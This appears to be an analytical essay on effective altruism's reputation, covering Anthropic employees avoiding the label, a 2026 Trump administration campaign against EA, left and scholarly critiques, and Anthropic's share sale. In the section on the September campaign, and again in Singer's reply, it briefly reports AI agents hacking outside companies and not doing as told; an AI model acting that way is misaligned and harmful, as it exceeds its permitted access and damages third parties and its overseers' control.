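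After Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, divided the company's newly rich employees into open effective altruists, those "hiding in plain sight", and the "EA-curious". A reader who accepts those categories will probably treat a denial of ties to effective altruism as evidence of hiding.

Openness about the ties also matters for the rest of the movement. A commenter on burner2's post pointed out that if EA organisations expect large gifts from Anthropic shareholders, they have a motive to go easy on Anthropic or be harder on OpenAI. Outsiders who know about the money can discount what those organisations recommend on AI policy, but fewer will know to do so if Anthropic's leaders play down the connection.

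### Fear, trauma and disagreement

Matt Reardon, who considers himself a friend of the people he was criticising, saw the Wired quotations as part of a wider habit. In his view, people who would happily have called themselves effective altruists before November 2022 became "EA-adjacent" because the name had acquired a bad reputation. He didn't object to people quietly leaving the forum, dropping the term and talking about AI safety in ordinary language. But he argued that anyone who asks about EA directly already knows something about it, so an evasive answer fools nobody and looks worse than the association did. He declined to call the quotations lies, and acknowledged that Wired might have chosen them unkindly.

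He drafted some better answers. Askell or Daniela Amodei could say she had been involved with EA for several years and still sympathised with its core ideas, but saw Anthropic's work as distinct from them. Or she could say she avoids ideological labels but is glad to have colleagues who use this one. The comparison with political ideology is fairly close to this second answer.

Reardon wondered why such capable people had handled a simple question so badly. He offered several guesses, which he called incomplete speculation. People born between about 1985 and 2000 attended university and began their careers when even a loose connection to a disgraced person could be ruinous, and when both apologising and arguing back usually made things worse. Some had probably hired communications advisers who tried to avoid every possible criticism and made their clients look frightened. Others used their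 own definitions of the label. A person may tell herself that "EAs" are reckless utilitarians who would gamble everything on a calculation, and so deny being one in good conscience, when the person asking only meant people who go to the conferences.

Reardon's main explanation was trauma. Early members had watched a student club grow within a decade into a movement with, by his figures, more than $40 billion behind it, and then lost over half of the money and their best-known figure in a few days. He thought the shock had left them believing that everyone else blamed them, when most outsiders barely knew EA existed. General polls support that last point, but they are weaker evidence about Silicon Valley. One forum user objected that many people there know of EA and believe it was behind Altman's dismissal.

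Reardon's commenters proposed other causes. One, identified only by a username, had supported EA since 2012 but stopped promoting it before FTX collapsed, after taking a complaint about a prominent blogger to CEA staff and getting what seemed a weak response. After the collapse, many more people could have felt that their leaders had ignored or missed warnings. Another user replied that the complaint was factually wrong. The first commenter answered, reasonably, that feeling betrayed can explain why someone drops the label, whether or not the feeling is justified.

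The same commenter suggested that people are unsure which part of EA a listener has in mind, much as a liberal Episcopalian might hesitate to say "I'm a Christian" to someone who had only met Mormons. Someone else thought people in EA want to look impartial, since a known Yankees fan who predicts a Yankees win gets less credit than someone who just follows baseball.

One commenter thought a disagreement about AGI mattered more than FTX in Anthropic's case. EA's AI safety wing treats it as an open question whether anyone should try to build AGI, and Anthropic has already decided to try. This explanation is plausible, and it would make refusing the label more respectable. But it doesn't explain the word "outdated", or why nobody at Anthropic gave Wired that reason.

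Researchers could test these explanations against each other, because they predict different behaviour:

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Fear for one's reputation after FTX | People who used the label before November 2022 avoid it in public but accept it in an anonymous survey |
| Lost trust in leaders | They also avoid the events and programmes those leaders run |
| Confusion over which part of EA is meant | They use the label with listeners who know the differences |
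| The wish to look impartial | They refuse most other labels too, and did so before FTX |
| Disagreement about building AGI | Staff of AI companies avoid the label more than people in global health, even if EA's reputation recovers |

The thread contains only anecdotes, mostly from people who still read the EA Forum. In the Rethink Priorities survey of December 2022, more respondents were reluctant to be linked with EA than doubted its principles, which suggests that people distanced themselves out of fear or lost trust rather than disagreement with those principles. But the respondents were members of the wider community, and we can't assume their answers apply to a handful of executives.

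Asking people for their reasons may not settle it either. One of Reardon's readers admitted that they might say "EA-adjacent" because their beliefs really differ, because they worry about future jobs, because they hope to be more persuasive, or because they unconsciously sense that EA is low in status, and that it's tempting to pick the most flattering reason afterwards. Avoiding the label also predates FTX's collapse. *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)* advised against using it in 2014, and a commenter from Britain recalled that many people working in EA fields there already avoided it before 2020.

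### The cost to those who stay

Reardon added in a footnote that AI safety has a "serious free rider problem". Most people in the field have some visible connection to EA, so if everyone who can drop the name does, those who can't will look more suspicious. He took the argument from Pham's *On owning our EA affiliation* (2024). Pham, who organises EA events in Switzerland, called the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each person avoids some trouble by keeping quiet, but then nobody credits EA with the good its supporters do. After a scandal, journalists and critics search for every connection, so the name ends up attached mainly to failures and the next person has even more reason to keep quiet.

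The effective altruism label had caused Pham some problems. Speakers had turned down invitations because of the name, and one said they would gladly come if the event were called something else. Pham's affiliation was also part of the reason for at least one failed job application.

But Pham also argued that openness benefits people in the end, and gave the example of an AI governance organisation that had always been frank about its founders' connection to EA. After the OpenAI board affair, its outside contacts came to ask what had happened instead of shunning it. One organisation and one job application are too few to show whether that experience or Pham's lost job is more typical. If openness usually helps, people who hide the connection are misjudging their own interests, and there is no prisoner's dilemma. But if it usually does harm, the dilemma is real, and an appeal to people's careers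 won't solve it.

Pham asked people only to be open about having learned from EA, which Pham called "affiliation", and not to adopt an identity. This addresses the objection that "effective altruist" sounds boastful, but not the objection of a commenter who thought the ideas spread best without any name, because many people who would listen to an argument about cost-effectiveness stop listening when they hear that it comes from a movement. Another commenter, disillusioned with the community but not with its principles, wanted data before making a sacrifice that might be useless, since if the scandals continued, the few who stayed loyal would suffer for a name that couldn't be saved.

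*You can just leave EA*, another forum post, rejects the obligation altogether. The writer had wanted "EA" to describe anyone who works out the best way to improve the world and then does it, but thought the movement had narrowed to careers and technical AI safety. The post suggests that people who constantly have to explain that they aren't like other effective altruists should consider whether the label fits them. This is good advice for someone whose beliefs or work have moved away from EA. Someone who still relies on EA funders and colleagues can give up the name too, but should still be candid about them when asked.

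## The label as a political target in autumn 2026

In September 2026, officials in Donald Trump's administration began using "effective altruism" as a name for what they opposed in the debate over AI regulation. Their main target was Anthropic, whose leaders had been declining the label for years. Writers on the left attacked EA in the same months, mainly over its money, and some people in the movement responded by publicly defending the name.

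### A contract, then a campaign

The first attack came earlier in 2026, during a dispute over a military contract. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's AI, but Anthropic refused to drop its guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, while OpenAI "rushed to sign on" (Scharpf, 2026, *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, dismissed Anthropic's stance as "defective altruism". Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, dates that remark only to "earlier this year". Hegseth also complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" used to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Forlini (2026) quoted this complaint alongside statements from September in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, but the wording suggests it also came from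 the contract dispute.

The September campaign was about how fast companies should develop AI. AI agents had hacked outside companies, and Dario Amodei called for the industry to "pace" its work. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also called for a slowdown. Shares in chip makers fell sharply after Amodei's warning. On 14 September Trump wrote of "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and told the head of the chip maker Nvidia that fears of an AI takeover were "a hoax".

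The same day, the technology office of the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, posted a picture on X of Trump with a raised fist and the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", and the office's account shared the interview that day. The dates come from the posts' numbers, in which X encodes the time. Scribner (2026) linked to both posts in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. By 17 September there had been a series of such posts, which Gold (2026) described in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*.

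A memo about EA began circulating in the White House the following week. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it for *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* and reported that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House. The adviser wrote that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". He or she named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the EA network, and called their ties "The Anthropic knot". The memo also mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried and covered abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but did not directly connect Amodei to any of those three topics.

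### The case against EA, and its uses

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former "AI czar", had been making a more developed case for several years. He argues that organisations linked to EA form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for strict regulation. He also argues that companies such as Anthropic talk about safety because the resulting rules would hurt their competitors, and that these rules would help China overtake the United States.

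Part of this is true. EA funders have paid for AI safety work for years, and many people in the field share donors, friends and former employers. A few donors' opinion can therefore look like the independent judgement of many organisations. The claim about Anthropic's motives is weaker. Altman, Hassabis and Musk run competing companies and had no obvious reason to join a campaign for rules that would favour Anthropic. Amodei also gave his warning shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when a fall in AI stocks could have cost the company a lot of money. But a company can be sincerely worried and still prefer the rules that suit it best, so legislators would have to judge each proposal separately.

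The argument about China is stronger against a slowdown by the United States alone than against an agreement that also binds China. But Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown too.

The memo's complaint about foreigners distorts the principle of impartiality. Effective altruists often help people abroad first because a dollar goes further in a poor country. Someone who believes a government owes more to its own citizens seriously disagrees with effective altruists who want to set government policy this way, but much less with those who are giving away their own money.

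Rethink Priorities estimated in 2025 that only 1 to 2% of American adults really knew what EA was, so few voters could check how the administration described it. The movement's membership also made it easy to caricature. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of members leaned left, about 69% were men, 75% were white, and the average age was 32.

Worry about AI, by contrast, was popular. In July 2026 YouGov found that 63% of Americans, including 56% of Republicans, thought AI was advancing too quickly. An official who called that worry foolish would have insulted many of Trump's own voters, but could have attributed it to an odd sect in California and offended almost nobody. Forlini similarly argues that attacking EA was a way to discredit the wider anxiety before it led to legislation.

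It is unclear whether the campaign worked. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and suggests that opposition to AI grew after the campaign began. But the hacking incidents and the warnings from AI companies came at about the same time, and could explain any rise just as well.

### Criticism from the left and from scholars

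Hostility to EA extended beyond Trump's allies. One Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous". But most critics on the left accused EA of serving the technology industry rather than obstructing it.

Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, a New Republic article, that Silicon Valley's elite embraced EA because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Some rich people do give their money away, as EA asks, but that doesn't answer an objection to their power. A billionaire who gives away 80% of a fortune still decides, without a vote from anyone else, which problems the money goes to.

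In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis examined the roughly $840 million in grants that Coefficient Giving made in 2025. By his count, nearly $490 million (58%) went to "long-term and existential risk", mostly AI safety, and about $150 million (18%) went to global health and development. Davis argued that AI safety fails two of Coefficient Giving's own tests for choosing a cause. He said it is no longer neglected, since investors valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion, and it isn't tractable, since nobody has a reliable technical plan for making AI safe. He concluded that the money mainly supports a comfortable circle of researchers, conferences and fellowships.

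Davis's grant figures seem to conflict with Zach Robinson's statement to AFP that global health had received much more money than AI for many years. Both may be right, because Robinson was speaking of many years and of the whole movement, including the many donors who give through GiveWell. Davis's conclusion is less well supported. Most of the money invested in Anthropic pays for building and selling AI, so its valuation is weak evidence of how well funded safety research is. A problem can also be tractable when no complete solution is in sight, as with cancer. But Davis is right to worry about a small field whose members fund, hire and evaluate one another, and whose results outsiders find hard to check.

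Davis also pointed out that safety research often makes AI more capable, a complaint many effective altruists share. Davis thinks some EA money speeds AI up, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's charge that it slows AI down. Both could be partly right, since the same funders pay for campaigns to regulate AI and for technical research that companies can use.

The philosopher Émile Torres made the harshest charges. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) called EA a dangerous cult and held its leaders partly responsible for Bankman-Fried. William MacAskill encouraged Bankman-Fried to earn money to give away, and EA's leaders repeated the story that he lived modestly, although he had private jets and a $35 million penthouse. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed CEA, spent $18.5 million on a country house near Oxford. Torres sees these as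 natural results of a philosophy that treats almost any expense or compromise as an investment in future good.

The story about Bankman-Fried's modest life was false, but Torres's further claim that EA's leaders lied about it needs evidence of what they knew. "Cult" is also a poor description of a movement that has no single leader and whose members criticise its main organisations on those organisations' own website. The point about reasoning is harder to dismiss, and the philosopher Kathleen Stock, who is no ally of the left, made it too. In *Effective Altruism's big payday*, Stock (2026) wrote that utilitarians can often convince themselves that "self-serving actions are for the general good". Effective altruists can reply that people of every creed do this, and that EA at least asks for numbers that others can check. That defence works only when the numbers are public, and most members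 learned about the country house after the purchase.

Scharpf, an economist trained in international development, objected that EA gets credit for other people's work. Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee had pioneered randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes before EA existed, work that won them the 2019 Nobel prize in economics. She is right about the history, though EA recommends using the best available research. She also accused Silicon Valley of using EA for "moral laundering", and noted that Anthropic spent more than 90 pages of its share prospectus warning investors about its technology, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Large donations would not excuse a company for creating such a risk. Anthropic's defenders therefore have to show that its work makes AI safer than it would otherwise be, and its donations can't prove or disprove that.

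### Money from Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Torres had predicted in September that the sale would bring EA "billions and billions of dollars", arguing that Anthropic is "basically an EA organization".

The sums are large. *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?* (Puel, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that up to $156 billion could go to philanthropy. That is more than 180 times what Coefficient Giving granted in 2025. Anthropic has also set up a Public Benefit Fund that is due to receive 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and employees have pledged shares worth billions. Stock cites a former employee who recalled being asked at his job interview whether he would give two-thirds of his shares to charity. He said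 yes, unsure whether the job depended on it.

TechCrunch's figure is an upper estimate for philanthropy of every kind, and nobody has published a reliable figure for the share that will go to EA causes. The donors could give to universities or museums instead. Their shares may also lose value before they sell them, and EA organisations have already seen with FTX the risk of relying on one company's wealth. But even a tenth of $156 billion would be eighteen times Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants, so Torres's forecast of "billions" is reasonable even if Anthropic is not an EA organisation.

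### How the movement responded

Robinson, whose Centre for Effective Altruism had already planned to improve EA's reputation, saw the attacks as an opportunity. He told AFP, in the report that eNCA carried, that the attention had made people curious about the movement and that he would rather explain it to them than withdraw from view. He thought EA's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". The public may misinterpret them, but the memo's author seems to have chosen the strangest examples on purpose. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it good that EA has no spokesperson, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

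Robinson cited attendance at EA Global in New York in mid-October as evidence that the movement was doing well. AFP gave no attendance figure, so readers can't compare turnout with that of earlier conferences. The conference also took place only a month after the Department of War's post, and many attendees may have decided to go before then.

Peter Singer defended the name more combatively, writing on 20 October that the department's post revealed more about the administration than about the movement. He pointed to GiveWell, which has directed $1.4 billion to charities that it expects to save more than 340,000 lives, and contrasted this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. He said he was not an "AI doomer", but thought the recent hacking by AI agents had vindicated people who warned years ago that AI might not do as it was told. The figures on lives saved are a good answer to the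 charge that EA neglects living people. But Singer ended by advising the administration on the midterm elections, which can only have helped those who wanted to present EA as part of the opposition.

Singer also cited The Economist, which in October put EA on its cover as "this century's biggest idea" and published a reply by MacAskill. According to Singer, the magazine's polling found "majority support" for EA among people familiar with its tenets, but he gave no percentage, sample size or question. If only 1 to 2% of Americans really know EA, a national poll of 1,500 would include only 15 to 30 of them, along with about 150 people who mistakenly said they knew it. The pollsters could have used the whole sample if they described EA first, but the result would then depend on their description. Singer compared this majority with Trump's net approval rating of minus 26, which is not a fair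 comparison because that rating covers the general public.

Olvera (2026), a former diplomat, argued in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that people were judging EA by its loudest minority, those who think AI is more likely than not to kill everyone. Most people she knows in AI safety work on narrower problems such as computer chips, cybersecurity and nuclear risk, and MacAskill had found the best-known book by the pessimists disappointing. She listed EA's less famous work, including funding for the final trial of a cheap malaria vaccine, campaigns against lead paint and support for building more housing. She also suspected that many of the pessimists deliberately exaggerate the danger to get people to act.

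Olvera bases this on people she knows, and a survey of AI safety researchers would be better evidence. The moderates she describes might not satisfy Sacks either, since someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% might still want strict regulation. Her defence of EA also involves some distancing. She describes AI safety as increasingly a separate movement, and says that many people who work in it "would rather not be called 'AI safety'".

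### Attacked under a name they had refused

The Amodeis refused the label but were still associated with effective altruism. Curi and Caputo printed 2025 statements by Daniela Amodei and Amanda Askell in the same article as the memo that called their company part of a "knot". The adviser had relied on connections, including Daniela Amodei's marriage to Holden Karnofsky, that rejecting the label doesn't change. Taking a new name did little to separate Coefficient Giving from EA either. When Scribner explained EA to Axios readers, he introduced Coefficient Giving as an "EA-linked organization" and gave its old name.

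Nobody knows how the autumn would have gone if Anthropic's leaders had answered differently. If they had called themselves effective altruists, the adviser's memo would have been easier to write, and the attacks might have started sooner. If they had instead described their ties to effective altruism frankly, as Matt Reardon had in the accounts he drafted for them, there might have been less to expose.

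The label may also have mattered less than the administration's quarrels with Amodei and Anthropic. Altman, Hassabis and Musk had also called for a slowdown, yet Trump's allies made Amodei the face of "doomerism". Curi and Caputo's sources said he was singled out for his politics and his focus on safety, and he had already fallen out with the administration that year. One senior official said the White House had advised against a meeting with Trump because "Dario's a little too weird". Sacks had been attacking EA for years, but the Pentagon took up his theme only once it had a dispute with Anthropic.
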